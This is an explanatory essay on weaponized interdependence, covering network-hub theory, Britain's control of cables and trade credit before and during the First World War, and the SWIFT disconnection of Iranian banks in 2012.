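# Weaponized interdependence: coercion through control of network hubs, by states and possibly by AI

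## Coercion through networks instead of rule over territory

Weaponized interdependence is the use of authority over the central points of an international network to gather information on others or to deny them access. In August 2018, for example, the French energy company Total gave up a gas project in Iran, as DW reported in *French energy giant Total officially pulls out of Iran*, because the United States had decided to restore its sanctions and Total could not get an exemption. The gas field was in Iran and Total's partners were Chinese and Iranian, but American banks took part in more than 90 percent of Total's financing. Total had already explained in *US withdrawal from the JCPOA* (2018), its statement on the American exit from the Iran nuclear agreement, that it could not risk losing those banks.

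The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named the practice in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They used the shape of the networks that carry money, information and goods to explain how a state can put pressure on people and firms it does not govern. A state may win one concession this way without gaining informal dominance, which is lasting influence over what another society does without annexing or administering its territory. Historians and economists were writing about informal dominance well before anyone applied network theory to it, and their work shows what lasting influence requires.

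### Informal empire and the influence of a trading partner

John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson argued in *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953) that the British Empire extended beyond the territory Britain ruled. Until then, most historians had measured the empire by that territory, and so saw indifference to empire in the mid-nineteenth century and enthusiasm for it in the decades after 1880. Of the roughly £1.2 billion in British credit that had accumulated overseas by 1880, no more than a sixth lay in the formal empire. By 1913 British investors had placed £999 million, over a quarter of their overseas investment, in Latin America, where Britain had few colonies. Gallagher and Robinson called this wider sphere "informal empire" and insisted that politics held it together as much as trade did.

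Britain usually began by obtaining a treaty of free trade and friendship from a weaker state, by agreement or by force. Merchants and investors followed, and after that Britain often had little need to intervene. In Argentina and Brazil, for example, the classes that lived off foreign trade worked in local politics to preserve the conditions it required. Britain was readier to annex territory where no cooperative government existed or where a rival power threatened to step in. Gallagher and Robinson summarized the policy as "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary", and concluded that formal and informal empire differ only in degree.

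One of their examples resembles modern pressure through networks more closely than the others. Between 1852 and 1877 Britain dominated the Boer republics in the South African interior without governing them, in part because they depended on ports along a strip of coast that Britain did govern. Britain had annexed Natal in 1843, and in the 1860s it maintained this dependence by keeping the Boers out of Delagoa Bay and St Lucia Bay, either of which would have given them their own outlet on the Indian Ocean.

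Informal control did not work everywhere. In the United States, British business turned the cotton South into a colonial economy, but the industrial regions won tariffs and the country was too strong to coerce. In China, Britain fought two wars for access but found few new customers because the economy remained largely self-sufficient. In Egypt, Anglo-French control of the public finances provoked hostility and then a revolt. Britain sent an expedition in 1882 to restore a friendly government, but it turned into a long occupation. Informal control tended to fail or end in direct rule unless the partner depended on the trade and had a local government strong enough to keep its agreements.

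The term "informal empire" remains contentious. Bernard Attard explains in *Informal Empire* that the central issue was whether imperial historians would accept a new concept of empire at all. Their reluctance has some basis, because a definition that includes both British railways in Brazil and the lead-up to the occupation of Egypt can easily stretch to cover any unequal trade.

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) when unequal trade gives one country power over another. He started from the ordinary finding that both partners gain from trade, so both lose if it stops, though not necessarily equally. Suppose that trade between a large country and a small one makes up 2 percent of the large country's foreign trade and 50 percent of the small one's. Stopping it would hurt some exporters in the large country but cause a depression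 in the small one. The large country's government can therefore ask for favours while the trade continues, perhaps without ever threatening to stop it.

Hirschman called this the "influence effect". It gives a government seeking influence a reason to be generous, for instance by paying a neighbour's farmers more than the world price, because the more the neighbour gains from the trade, the more it stands to lose if the trade ends. Hirschman had in mind Nazi Germany's dealings with the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe. Few people noticed his book at the time. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing in March 2026, could find only one brief summary of it in a political science journal. The field it founded, geoeconomics, has now revived.

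Hirschman's argument covers only trade between two countries. Explaining how Washington broke up a deal between the French company Total and its Iranian and Chinese partners requires a theory of the whole network.

### How networks come to have hubs

Farrell and Newman take their terms from network theory. A *node* is an actor or a place in the network, such as a bank or a computer that exchanges internet traffic. A *tie* is a connection between two nodes, along which money, information or influence can travel. The *degree* of a node is the number of ties it has. A *hub* is a node with far more ties than most, so a large share of all connections or flows passes through it.

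When thousands of firms choose their own partners, their ties are often spread unevenly. In a network of five banks, for example, Bank A might have ties to all the others, while B and C are also tied to each other, and D and E are tied only to A. The degree, or number of ties, is then 4 for A, 2 each for B and C, and 1 each for D and E. Suppose a sixth bank wants to join but can form only one tie. If it connects to A, it can reach B, C, D and E through one intermediary. If it connects to D, it needs two intermediaries to reach B, C or E. A is therefore the better choice, though some newcomers will choose another bank for other reasons, such as a family connection there.

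In the simplest model of this, the newcomer picks each bank with a probability proportional to its degree, so it picks A four times in ten and D one time in ten. Network theorists call this tendency *preferential attachment*. If 100 banks join one after another under this rule, each with one tie, A ends up with about 19 ties on average and D with about 5, though nobody set out to make A a hub. If the newcomers had picked every bank with equal probability, A would have averaged about 7 ties and D about 4, and A's expected lead would have stayed at three ties.

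Farrell and Newman describe other mechanisms with the same result. *Network effects* arise when a service, such as a telephone system, becomes more useful to each user as others join. They draw newcomers to the network that already has the most members. Central nodes have more information because they handle more transactions and deal with more partners, and others connect to them to get it. Network operators also save money by routing traffic through a centre.

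The argument requires only that ties in a network be distributed very unequally, not that they follow a particular statistical distribution. This inequality has to be established for each network, because a network that grew by a different rule would have more evenly distributed ties. To establish it, Farrell and Newman rely on studies of trade and banking that found the United States and the United Kingdom exceptionally well connected in financial networks.

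Once a hub exists, its users find it hard to leave. Suppose a rival to bank A offers the same service at half the price. A bank that switches alone pays less but can't reach anyone. It gains only if most of its partners switch too, and each of them faces the same problem. A challenger therefore has to offer something better and persuade many users to move at about the same time. Farrell and Newman give the example of Facebook, which competitors with ostensibly better or less invasive products could not dislodge because people had little reason to move without their friends. They accept that networks can change in the longer term, and claim only that no single user can do much about them over the short to medium term.

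Firms built centralized networks on their own, to save costs or gain a monopoly, and this gave states a means of coercion that nobody had designed. The hubs are mostly in the advanced industrial economies, above all the United States. Farrell and Newman argue that this is partly because American and other Western firms led the relevant technologies when the most recent wave of globalization came.

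### Two effects and two conditions

A state can use a hub in two ways. The first is to watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people at the centre could observe everyone else. Banks keep searchable records and phones act as sensors for commercial reasons, so a state with access to a hub can draw on far more information than its own agencies could collect. It can learn what an adversary is planning or who is paying whom, and use that in negotiations or to prevent a specific move. The adversary may know it is being watched and still have no practical way to communicate without using the hub.

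The *chokepoint effect* is the power to limit or deny others the use of a hub. A state can bar someone outright or penalize those who use the hub in ways it dislikes. The effect is stronger when the network is more concentrated. If all payments run through one or two institutions, a state can shut a target out of the whole network by giving orders to those institutions, whereas a target shut out of one institution among fifty can switch to another.

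Using a network to watch an adversary conflicts to some extent with cutting the adversary off. A state that expels an adversary from a network can no longer read the adversary's traffic there, so a government that values the information has a reason to leave the connection open.

The theory's first condition for exploiting a hub is *jurisdiction*, meaning legal or physical authority over the firm or facility that runs it. A state without jurisdiction cannot exploit the hub, however large its army, though it may be able to disrupt it. If the important hubs lie in two or three jurisdictions, the governments have to act together. In 2019, Farrell and Newman thought that only the United States, the European Union and, increasingly, China were in a position to benefit.

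The second condition is that a government needs domestic laws that let it give orders to the hub and an agency able to enforce them. The United States has the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers sanctions. The European Union had no equivalent, and its members had to agree unanimously before it could impose formal sanctions. Norms and domestic opposition can also constrain a government. European privacy law limits how much data commercial internet providers may keep, so European governments have less to examine. Citizens may also resist a new power of surveillance or exclusion because they fear their own government will use it against them.

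Farrell and Newman tested the theory on two networks that differ in these respects. The main provider of *financial messaging*, the exchange of payment instructions between banks, has its headquarters in Belgium, so they expected the United States and its European allies to be able to watch the network and exclude others from it as long as they agreed to do so. In internet communications, they expected the United States to be able to watch even without its allies' consent, but not to exclude, because it had no legal means of ordering its technology companies to cut other countries off. Their histories of the two networks fit both expectations.

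The two cases give the theory some support, though Farrell and Newman call the exercise a "plausibility probe", and the United States is the leading power in both. The second condition is also rather loose. To explain why Washington did not close off the internet to its adversaries, Farrell and Newman cite the missing institutions, but also the belief of several administrations that an open internet served American interests, which is a matter of preference rather than capacity. A government that prefers not to use a chokepoint looks the same from outside as one that cannot, and if its preferences change, it may build the institutions quickly, as the United States did with surveillance after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

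### Why a hub differs from a large market

States had economic leverage over one another long before they had these networks. A country with many consumers has *market power* because it can threaten to close its market. A country that supplies something its customer cannot get elsewhere has the kind of leverage Hirschman described. In both cases the coercing state withholds its own trade.

Authority over a hub lets a state interfere in trade between other countries. Farrell and Newman argue that if the United States and the European Union could only have shut their adversaries out of American and European markets, the adversaries would have turned to other financial partners and the measures would have been far less effective. A hub can also give a state information that its own trade would not, such as records of payments between two foreign banks.

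It is just as important that a cutoff hurts the hub less than the member it cuts off. In the five-bank example at the start, if A cuts off D, A loses one of its four ties, while D loses its only connection to the other banks. If A had 19 ties, losing one would hardly affect it. Trade between two countries can be lopsided too, but at a hub the imbalance grows with each new member.

The sources of power are hard to separate in practice, as Total's withdrawal from Iran shows. The company listed three things it might lose under American penalties: dollar financing through American banks, its American shareholders (who held more than 30 percent of its stock) and its operations in the United States, where it had more than $10 billion of capital employed. The dependence on banks fits the theory of hubs. The threat to its operations reflects market power, which the United States would have had over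 Total without any network. Total did not say which of these losses alone would have made it leave, so its withdrawal does not by itself show how much the hub mattered.

### The liberal account and the limits of the theory

Farrell and Newman wrote against a view of globalization that they call liberal, as the term is used in international relations. Its best-known statement comes from Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who in the 1970s described a condition of "complex interdependence," in which many kinds of actors besides states are involved, the many issues have no fixed order of importance, and military force is of little use. They recognized that a country without substitutes for its imports was open to pressure, but stressed that dependence tends to run in both directions, which gives each side a reason for restraint. Their 2000 essay *Globalization* extended the account to the globalized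 economy.

In *US is not the world's hub*, a 2002 article for The Christian Science Monitor, Nye called it a mistake to picture the world as the hub and spokes of an American empire. He granted that the picture had some truth, since the United States had the largest capital market and the only military with global reach. But networks have different shapes in different fields, and Nye thought the image fitted military affairs most closely. He and Keohane also expected the imbalances to shrink over time, as countries that had been linked only through a centre built connections to one another.

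Anne-Marie Slaughter, another scholar in this tradition, compared the globalized world to a web rather than a chessboard. Many paths may connect any two points in a web, so skilled diplomacy means finding the right partners for a task. Power in such a world is mostly "power with" others rather than "power over" them.

Farrell and Newman accept that the world is full of networks but dispute their shape. If new members prefer well-connected partners, growth strengthens the centre, and the alternative paths that Slaughter counts on are few or expensive. They looked for evidence in finance and the internet, the two areas that people most often cited as decentralized, and found hubs in both. Their argument is stronger in the short to medium term, because alternative paths give little protection to a bank whose partners all use the same one.

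The two sides disagree less about the long term than the polemic suggests. Farrell and Newman write that states stay in a network only as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and that each use of a hub as a weapon gives others a reason to build alternatives. American allies in Western Europe are best placed to do so, since they have hubs of their own or could credibly set them up. The imbalances may well shrink, as Keohane and Nye expected, but because of coercion rather than the ordinary growth of trade.

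"Weaponized Interdependence" acknowledges that its theory does not cover much of the economy, and its main example is oil. Oil has many sellers and buyers, a cargo refused in one place can go to another, and no single institution stands at the center of the market. Particular straits and pipelines may still matter, but that is a question of geography and naval power. Some other industries are not very international, or do not rest on networks of exchange. A country that trades little with the outside world is also a poor target, because it sends little through the hubs and can manage better without them, though it loses the benefits of that trade every year.

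The theory is least developed on how the target responds. Jurisdiction and institutions determine who can shut a party out of a hub. The harm this does depends on the party's *outside option*, the best arrangement still available to it, and a government may accept great harm before it gives up something it considers vital. Total had less than €40 million invested in the Iranian project and more than $10 billion in the United States, so its choice was easy. The Iranian government, the real target, had much more at stake in its nuclear program than Total had in a gas field.

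## Britain's cables and financial markets before and during the First World War

Britain had the main hubs of the world economy on its territory before the United States did. Around 1910 most of them were in London, and the British navy had plans to use them against Germany. After war began in 1914, Britain within weeks gave up most of its attempt to shut Germany out of world trade, but it kept reading German messages throughout the war.

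### What Britain controlled

Submarine telegraph cables carried the world's urgent news, diplomatic messages and commercial orders. Jorma Ahvenainen, a historian of the telegraph, puts the British or British-owned share of these cables at about 80 percent until the First World War. Standpoint (2019), reviewing a book by the historian Heidi Tworek, gives a lower figure of more than half for 1913. The share depends partly on which companies count as British. Tworek (2016) points out in *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* that most cables belonged to private multinational companies with head offices in London, many of them Anglo-American. The British government did not run the cables, but it decided who could land one on British soil. In the late 1890s, after ten years of negotiations, it refused a German-American cable, and the owners had to lay it through the Azores.

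This network would have been hard to break. According to the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, an official committee calculated in 1911 that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and 5 to isolate South Africa. Britain and its telegraph companies also owned most of the equipment for cutting and repairing cables.

British owners had about 39 percent of the world's merchant tonnage in 1914. Much of the world's shipping was insured in London through the Lloyd's market. The 1914-1918-online article *War Finance (Great Britain and Ireland)* describes Britain's earnings from shipping and insurance as unmatched.

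London's market in trade credit came closest to being a hub in the network-theory sense. Suppose a coffee exporter in Brazil sells a cargo to a merchant in Hamburg for £1,000, payable in three months. The exporter wants the money now, but no lender in Brazil knows the merchant. The merchant therefore pays a London bank to accept a *bill of exchange*, a written order to pay £1,000 on the due date. By accepting the bill, the bank promises to pay even if the merchant fails. The exporter can sell the bill at once, for perhaps £990, to an investor who doesn't know either trader but trusts the bank.

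Accominotti, Lucena-Piquero and Ugolini (2020), in *The Origination and Distribution of Money Market Instruments*, examined all 23,493 bills that the Bank of England bought from other holders in 1906 and reconstructed the network of firms behind them. They found that the global market relied on the London firms that accepted and traded the bills, because these firms made up for lenders' lack of information about distant borrowers. A German merchant without access to London would have had trouble buying coffee from Brazil, even though neither country was British.

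### A plan to break Germany's economy quickly

The historian Nicholas Lambert argues in *Planning Armageddon* (2012) that the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, intended to use these services as a weapon. Epstein, Brobst and colleagues (2014) set out the argument and largely accept it in *Roundtable XV 18*, a discussion of the book that includes a response from Lambert.

The traditional weapon was the blockade, in which warships stop individual cargoes, but by 1900 this had become difficult. Trade had grown enormously, and shippers could use the telegraph to change a cargo's buyer or destination mid-voyage, so a naval officer often could not tell who owned the goods or where they were going. If Britain denied Germany ships, insurance, credit and cables, many cargoes would never leave port. German merchants would be unable to pay for or move goods, and their failures would spread to banks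 and factories. An Admiralty memorandum of 1908 predicted "unemployment, distress, &c., and eventually bankruptcy".

A panic in 1907 had just shown how fast a financial shock could travel. The writer Norman Angell concluded that industrial economies were so closely tied that a war between them would be too costly to be rational. In Lambert's account, the Admiralty saw that the country that controlled those ties might win a war quickly. Britain would suffer too, but it could keep using the services it controlled while Germany could not. Britain also had reason to act quickly, because its advantage lay in finance and commerce, and Germany's industrial strength would matter more the longer a war lasted.

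In 1912 a committee under Lord Desart endorsed the idea. That December the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the government on strategy, accepted its main recommendation at a meeting that nine senior ministers attended, including the prime minister, Herbert Asquith. The government then authorized the Admiralty to begin certain measures as soon as war broke out. This was a considerable political risk for a Liberal government committed to free trade, and Lambert treats it as evidence that ministers had adopted the plan in earnest.

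Britain entered the war on 4 August 1914 and put the measures into force by proclamations and orders. By the end of the month it had relaxed them, and it soon abandoned most of them. British bankers and shippers who profited from trade with Germany complained to the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for commerce, which took their side. Officials there and at the Treasury had warned in 1912 that Germany was Britain's best customer and that Britain would need its trade to pay for a war. They cited the Crimean War of the 1850s, when Britain had profited from continuing to trade with Russia, its enemy.

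The United States objected more forcefully. Farmers in the American South had borrowed against their cotton crop and now had no ships to carry it to Europe. Cotton prices fell, the dollar dropped against the pound, and Treasury Secretary William McAdoo feared that the country would default on its foreign debts. President Woodrow Wilson depended on southern voters and faced congressional elections in three months. He tried to transfer German merchant ships sheltering in American ports to the American flag so that they could carry the cotton.

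On 17 August Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, ordered officers to take great care with neutral ships, because it was "of prime importance" to keep the United States friendly. In October Britain let most goods through to neutral ports, and many went on to Germany. American trade with Scandinavia rose sharply that winter, and Lambert suspects that London banks financed much of this trade and British ships carried it.

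Lambert mostly blames quarrels between government departments for the retreat. Harold James, who reviewed the book alongside Epstein and colleagues, finds another explanation in its evidence: the first victims were neutral countries, above all the United States. In the earlier example of five banks, A could cut off D without harming B or C. In 1914, however, the members of the network owed one another money, so a farmer in Georgia who could not sell cotton also could not repay a lender. The war would have disrupted the cotton trade anyway, and it is hard to say how much of the damage British measures caused. But the US government blamed Britain, and Britain had to respond.

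### The dispute over the navy's intentions

Several historians reject Lambert's reading of the documents. Matthew Seligmann argues in *Failing to Prepare for the Great War* that the navy hoped economic pressure would bring the German fleet out to fight, and did not expect the pressure itself to defeat Germany. The German fleet was smaller than Britain's and likely to stay in harbour, where it still tied down most of the British navy. If Britain stopped German trade, an angry German public might force the fleet to sea.

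War plans from 1908 to 1913 repeat this aim. Rear-Admiral Ernest Troubridge, who oversaw the navy's planning, explained it twice to the Desart committee, whose report Lambert relies on. Troubridge said more suffering would "excite public opinion in Germany to insist on the fleet coming out".

Seligmann also points to the navy's inaction after May 1912, when it gave up its plan for a close blockade of the German coast because submarines and mines had made the operation too dangerous. It could still seize German ships and take *contraband*, meaning war materials on their way to the enemy, from neutral ships. Naval planners thought this much weaker than a blockade, since Germany could import through neutral countries such as the Netherlands. Yet they showed little alarm and did not extend the narrow list of contraband that Britain had argued for in 1909. They would probably have done more if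 they had been counting on economic collapse to win the war.

This evidence is strong on ships and cargoes but weaker on credit, insurance and cables, which Seligmann says little about and which Britain could have withheld without a blockade. The powers the government gave the Admiralty in advance still suggest that some ministers took the idea seriously, though not that they expected it to bring a quick victory.

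Seligmann lists other critics, including Christopher Bell, Alan Kramer and John Coogan, whose 2015 article calls the plan a myth in its title. Lambert's response in the roundtable, from January 2014, predates both Coogan's article and Seligmann's. In it Lambert defended his view of Wilson's policy against Coogan's earlier work, but conceded that he should have followed up hints that Britain had tried to put financial pressure on Germany during the 1911 crisis over Morocco.

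Lambert and Seligmann agree that neutral objections and the harm to British trade limited what Britain could do. Britain eventually built a far harsher system, announcing in March 1915 that it would stop all goods going to or coming from Germany and creating a Ministry of Blockade in 1916. But according to Seligmann, it had to worry about neutral opinion until the United States joined the war in 1917.

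### Cut cables and the Zimmermann telegram

In the first days of the war, British ships cut Germany's transatlantic cables. Britain needed its navy for this because it had no jurisdiction over the lines. Germany could still send wireless messages and letters, but for secure telegrams to the Americas it now depended on other countries' cables. According to Brookings' *Huawei meets history*, Berlin had to route traffic through British networks despite the risk of interception.

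The most famous interception came in January 1917. Arthur Zimmermann, the head of the German foreign office, wanted to offer Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the war, with Texas, New Mexico and Arizona as the reward. Germany had no cable of its own to Mexico, but President Wilson, who hoped to mediate a peace, had allowed German diplomats to send coded messages over the American government's line, which ran from Europe to Washington through London. On 16 January Zimmermann used it to send the offer to the German embassy in Washington, which forwarded it to Mexico by commercial telegraph.

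Codebreakers in Room 40, a department of the Admiralty, copied the message as it passed through Britain and soon read part of it. They were able to intercept it because they were watching the communications of the United States, a friendly neutral, as well as the enemy's. Lambert concludes that British naval intelligence read American diplomatic traffic from the start of the war, rather than from around the middle, as historians had thought.

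Britain could not show Washington the telegram without revealing how it had intercepted it. Its agents obtained a second copy in Mexico City, and in late February Britain gave the Americans the text with a cover story that concealed the first interception. Newspapers published it on 1 March, Zimmermann admitted that it was genuine, and the United States declared war in April. Germany's submarine attacks on merchant shipping, over which Wilson had already broken off relations in February, probably mattered more than the telegram.

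Britain could keep reading telegrams with little harm to itself, whereas denying others access to its networks hurt Britain too. Reading telegrams did not drive customers away from British bankers, and neutral governments did not protest because they did not know it was happening. Acting on the information was harder, because Britain then risked exposing its source. Cutting Germany's own cables also gave Britain more to read, because the lines it left open were ones it could watch. The intercepted Zimmermann telegram helped bring the United States into the war, which in turn helped remove the main obstacle to a tighter blockade.

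### Germany's wireless network

Germany had started looking for an alternative to British cables long before Britain cut any German ones. During the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, Britain censored news from South Africa, and German and French officials feared that it would use its control over cables against them too. Wireless telegraphy, which sent Morse code through the air, offered a way to communicate without cables. In 1903 two German electrical firms founded Telefunken with the Kaiser's encouragement, and in its early years government contracts brought in 70 to 80 percent of its revenue. By 1914 Telefunken had built stations in Germany's main African colonies, in China, on several Pacific islands and on the east coast of the United States.

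Tworek argues that fear of British plans drove much of this investment, and that some of the fears were mistaken. German studies treated the cable companies as instruments of the British state. German generals also believed that the Marconi company was building a worldwide wireless network with British support, but the Admiralty cancelled a contract with Marconi in 1913. Farrell and Newman expect states to build alternatives after someone uses a hub against them, whereas Germany did so because it suspected that Britain might. The United States was not Britain's enemy, but its policymakers were also looking for ways around British cables, according to a review of Rita Zajácz's *Reluctant Power* (LSE 2020).

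Germany's alternative to British cables was wireless, which could not be cut but depended on stations that enemy troops could capture. Australian troops attacked the German station in New Guinea in September 1914, and British forces had taken the ones in South-West Africa by early 1915. The stations in the United States survived, but American officials could censor their messages, and about one in ten transmissions from Nauen, the main station near Berlin, did not arrive. Wireless was also less secure than the Germans believed. British codebreakers in Room 40 had obtained the German navy's codebooks and were decoding its signals, so German wireless traffic gave Britain another source of intelligence.

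From mid-1916 the German government planned a world radio network with large stations in neutral territory (Mexico, South America, China and the Dutch East Indies), where Britain could not destroy them. The War Ministry put the cost at two to three million marks. Telefunken was to build the stations and hide the government's role. Engineers went to Java in 1917, but the equipment there did not communicate properly with the station at Nauen, in Germany, before the war ended.

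In China, Telefunken worked through a Danish engineer, Sophus Larsen, who signed a contract for three stations in November 1917. The Chinese government then wanted proof that he had £500,000. Larsen could not tell Berlin this directly, because his letters and telegrams had to cross enemy territory. He wrote to his brother and sister in Denmark, at one point disguising the project as a hospital, and they passed the news on. Telefunken spent months trying to work out what he needed. By the time it sent an executive to Copenhagen with the money in April 1918, Larsen had transferred the contract to a company in Tokyo.

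## SWIFT bank messaging and the pressure on Iran

Most banks that pay one another across borders now send their payment messages securely through SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, a cooperative with headquarters near Brussels. The United States has searched SWIFT's records for evidence of terrorist financing since 2001. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, and three years later Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks again in 2018, but no similar agreement followed.

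### The message and the money

Suppose an Italian coffee roaster owes a Kenyan exporter $50,000. *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023) explains how banks handle such a payment. The roaster's bank in Milan and the exporter's bank in Nairobi have no accounts with each other, but each keeps dollars at a bank in New York, called its *correspondent bank*. The Milan bank takes $50,000 from the roaster's account and sends its correspondent a SWIFT message with the amount, currency, date and recipient's name. The correspondent deducts the sum from the Milan bank's account and sends it through the American domestic payment system to the Nairobi bank's correspondent. That bank adds the money to the Nairobi bank's account and confirms this in another SWIFT message, and the Nairobi bank credits the exporter.

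SWIFT carries the messages but doesn't hold the money. If SWIFT disconnected the Nairobi bank, the bank's dollars would still be in New York, and the bank could ask for them by telephone or email. But staff in New York would have to check by hand that each request was genuine, and few banks would do that for a small customer. If the Nairobi bank instead lost its account in New York, it could still exchange SWIFT messages but would have no way to receive the $50,000 there.

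SWIFT's message formats are public, so any group of banks can copy them and set up its own network, but persuading everyone else to join is much harder.

### How SWIFT became hard to avoid

Banks used to send payment instructions by Telex, a network of teleprinters. Telex messages had no standard format, and a single cross-border transaction often took more than ten of them. In the early 1970s the bank now called Citibank developed a replacement and tried to make its correspondent banks adopt it. European banks and Citibank's American competitors did not want to depend on a system that one bank owned. SWIFT was founded in 1973 by 239 banks from 15 countries, which based it in Belgium to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London.

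SWIFT's messaging service connected 518 institutions in 22 countries when it started in 1977, according to SWIFT's *Our story*. By the end of the 1980s, more than 2,800 institutions were sending nearly 300 million messages a year. For 2024, SWIFT reported more than 11,500 institutions in 224 countries and territories, and 13.4 billion messages, or about 53 million on an average day. The daily record passed 68 million in 2025, according to SWIFT's *A year of shared progress* (2025). SWIFT estimates that the transactions in its messages add up to the value of the world's annual output roughly every three days.

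Regulation helped the network grow. SWIFT had refused to admit the French post office, La Poste, because it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to open its network to others. Farrell and Newman note that more institutions then joined and came to depend on it. Most countries have since closed their Telex services, so banks can't go back to that older system.

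### Reading the messages

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone operator, and that investigators should go to the banks. Lenny Schrank, SWIFT's former chief executive, later recalled this as the moment when "we first began to think the unthinkable", namely that governments would want the data.

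After the attacks of September 11, 2001, SWIFT could not so easily refuse to hand over its records. It kept a complete copy of them at a data centre in Virginia, where American law applied. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control served subpoenas on SWIFT's American operations, and the Treasury used the records for its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program.

According to Cipriani and colleagues, the first subpoenas covered every message SWIFT had carried within a given period, and later ones specified dates and countries. SWIFT (2007) emphasized that, under limits it had negotiated, analysts could search only for people or organizations with an identified link to terrorism, and SWIFT's auditors reviewed every query. Both accounts can be true, because the Treasury could collect many messages and search only a few. American officials said that in 2007 and 2008 analysts searched less than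 one percent of what the Treasury had received.

The New York Times and other newspapers revealed the program in June 2006. SWIFT had told its board and the central banks that oversee it, but not its members. Belgium's privacy commission and a group of European privacy regulators both concluded that SWIFT had broken European law. SWIFT disagreed, and in December a Belgian prosecutor decided not to take legal action.

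SWIFT then reorganized its network by creating a European zone, which most countries chose to join, and keeping that zone's messages in the Netherlands and Switzerland. American subpoenas no longer covered those messages, so Washington needed European consent to get them. The European Parliament refused consent on 11 February 2010 by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions (European Parliament, *EU/USA agreement*, 2010).

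Washington sent Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner to defend the program. On 8 July the European Parliament approved a revised agreement by 484 votes to 109. Finextra's *MEPs nod through Swift data sharing deal* lists three gains cited by members of the Parliament: Europol, the EU's police agency, would check American requests; an EU representative in the United States would monitor the searches; and the EU would start work on its own system so that it would no longer have to send data to the United States in bulk. More than twelve years later, the US Treasury's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Questions and Answers* still described such a system as something the EU might decide to build.

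Farrell and Newman think the dominant parties in European politics quietly approved of the surveillance as long as the United States shared the results. By the end of 2022, the United States had given European authorities more than 160,930 leads, some for investigations of the 2015 attacks in Paris and the 2016 attacks in Brussels. The number of leads doesn't show how many attacks the program prevented, and the Treasury has an interest in making its program look useful. But a reviewer appointed by the EU also found the leads extremely valuable.

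Under the agreement, analysts may search the data only for information about terrorism, not about the spread of nuclear weapons. At least officially, then, the program gave the United States little information about Iran's nuclear purchases, so it had little of that information to lose by having Iranian banks expelled.

### The disconnection of 2012

About 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions used SWIFT in 2010. Until then, SWIFT had resisted calls to expel members for political reasons. In 2004, for example, human rights groups asked it to remove banks owned by Myanmar's military rulers, and SWIFT declined because no EU law required it to.

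In January 2012 United Against Nuclear Iran, a campaign group led by prominent American policymakers, wrote to SWIFT that Iran was using the network to finance a nuclear weapons program. On 2 February the Senate Banking Committee adopted a measure that would have let the US government penalize SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. Cipriani and colleagues write that the United States passed the measure that month, but Farrell and Newman report only the committee's vote. The threat was credible either way, because SWIFT had substantial business in the United States.

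SWIFT announced that it would disconnect the banks once the EU had made its position clear. On 15 March the EU's member governments prohibited messaging services for Iranian banks whose assets they had frozen, including Iran's central bank. Regulation 267/2012 put the decision into effect (Cleary Gottlieb, *EU implements strengthened Iran sanctions*). SWIFT called disconnection "an extraordinary and unprecedented step" (SWIFT 2012) and carried it out two days later. DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) put the number at about 30.

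European governments acted partly because of their own worries about Iran's nuclear program, but Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU would have acted without American pressure. They also think the United States would have struggled to act alone in 2012 if the Europeans had united against it.

The EU had frozen these banks' assets before March, so European firms could already do little business with them. The disconnection mattered more for Iran's trade with countries outside the EU. An Asian refinery could still buy Iranian oil without breaking European law, but its bank could no longer use SWIFT to send payment instructions to a listed Iranian bank. In *EU expands sanctions against Iran* (2012), White & Case expected the ban to affect Iranian companies' transactions worldwide, including sales of crude oil.

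### Separating SWIFT's effect from the other sanctions

Iran exported about 2.5 million barrels of oil a day in 2011 and about 1.5 million in 2012, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, and its oil output fell by 17 percent. Oil export revenue fell from $95 billion to $69 billion, as the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) reported in *Part I: Iran Oil Sales Plummet*. By the end of September 2012, the Iranian rial had lost two-thirds of its market value. Inflation later rose above 50 percent, according to a Congressional Research Service summary that USIP published, and the economy shrank slightly from 2012 to 2013.

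Several other measures hit Iran in the same months. An American law signed on 31 December 2011 pressed other countries to buy less Iranian oil, and an EU embargo on that oil took full effect on 1 July 2012. The EU also barred its insurers from covering tankers that carried Iranian oil, much as the British Admiralty had once hoped to deny insurance to German trade. The Energy Information Administration considered the insurance ban particularly effective because it forced even Asian customers to halt imports for a time.

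EU countries had been buying about 20 percent of Iran's oil exports, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012). That is about 0.5 million barrels a day. By the end of 2012, exports had fallen by about 1.25 million barrels a day, so even if the embargo ended all sales to the EU, it would explain only about 40 percent of the drop. Buyers elsewhere were responsible for the rest. They may have cut back because of the American law, the insurance ban or the difficulty of paying Iran, but the export figures don't show how much each reason mattered.

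Iran's disconnection from SWIFT coincided with other changes, so nobody can measure its effect directly. The best evidence that payments mattered in their own right is that Iran had trouble collecting money for oil it had already sold. The business news site Zawya (2013) reported that invoices worth as much as $65 billion had not been paid in full. Much of Iran's oil revenue also sat unused in accounts abroad. But this evidence reflects Iran's exclusion from international banking as a whole. Many foreign banks would have refused Iranian business even if Iran had stayed connected to SWIFT, because they feared American penalties.

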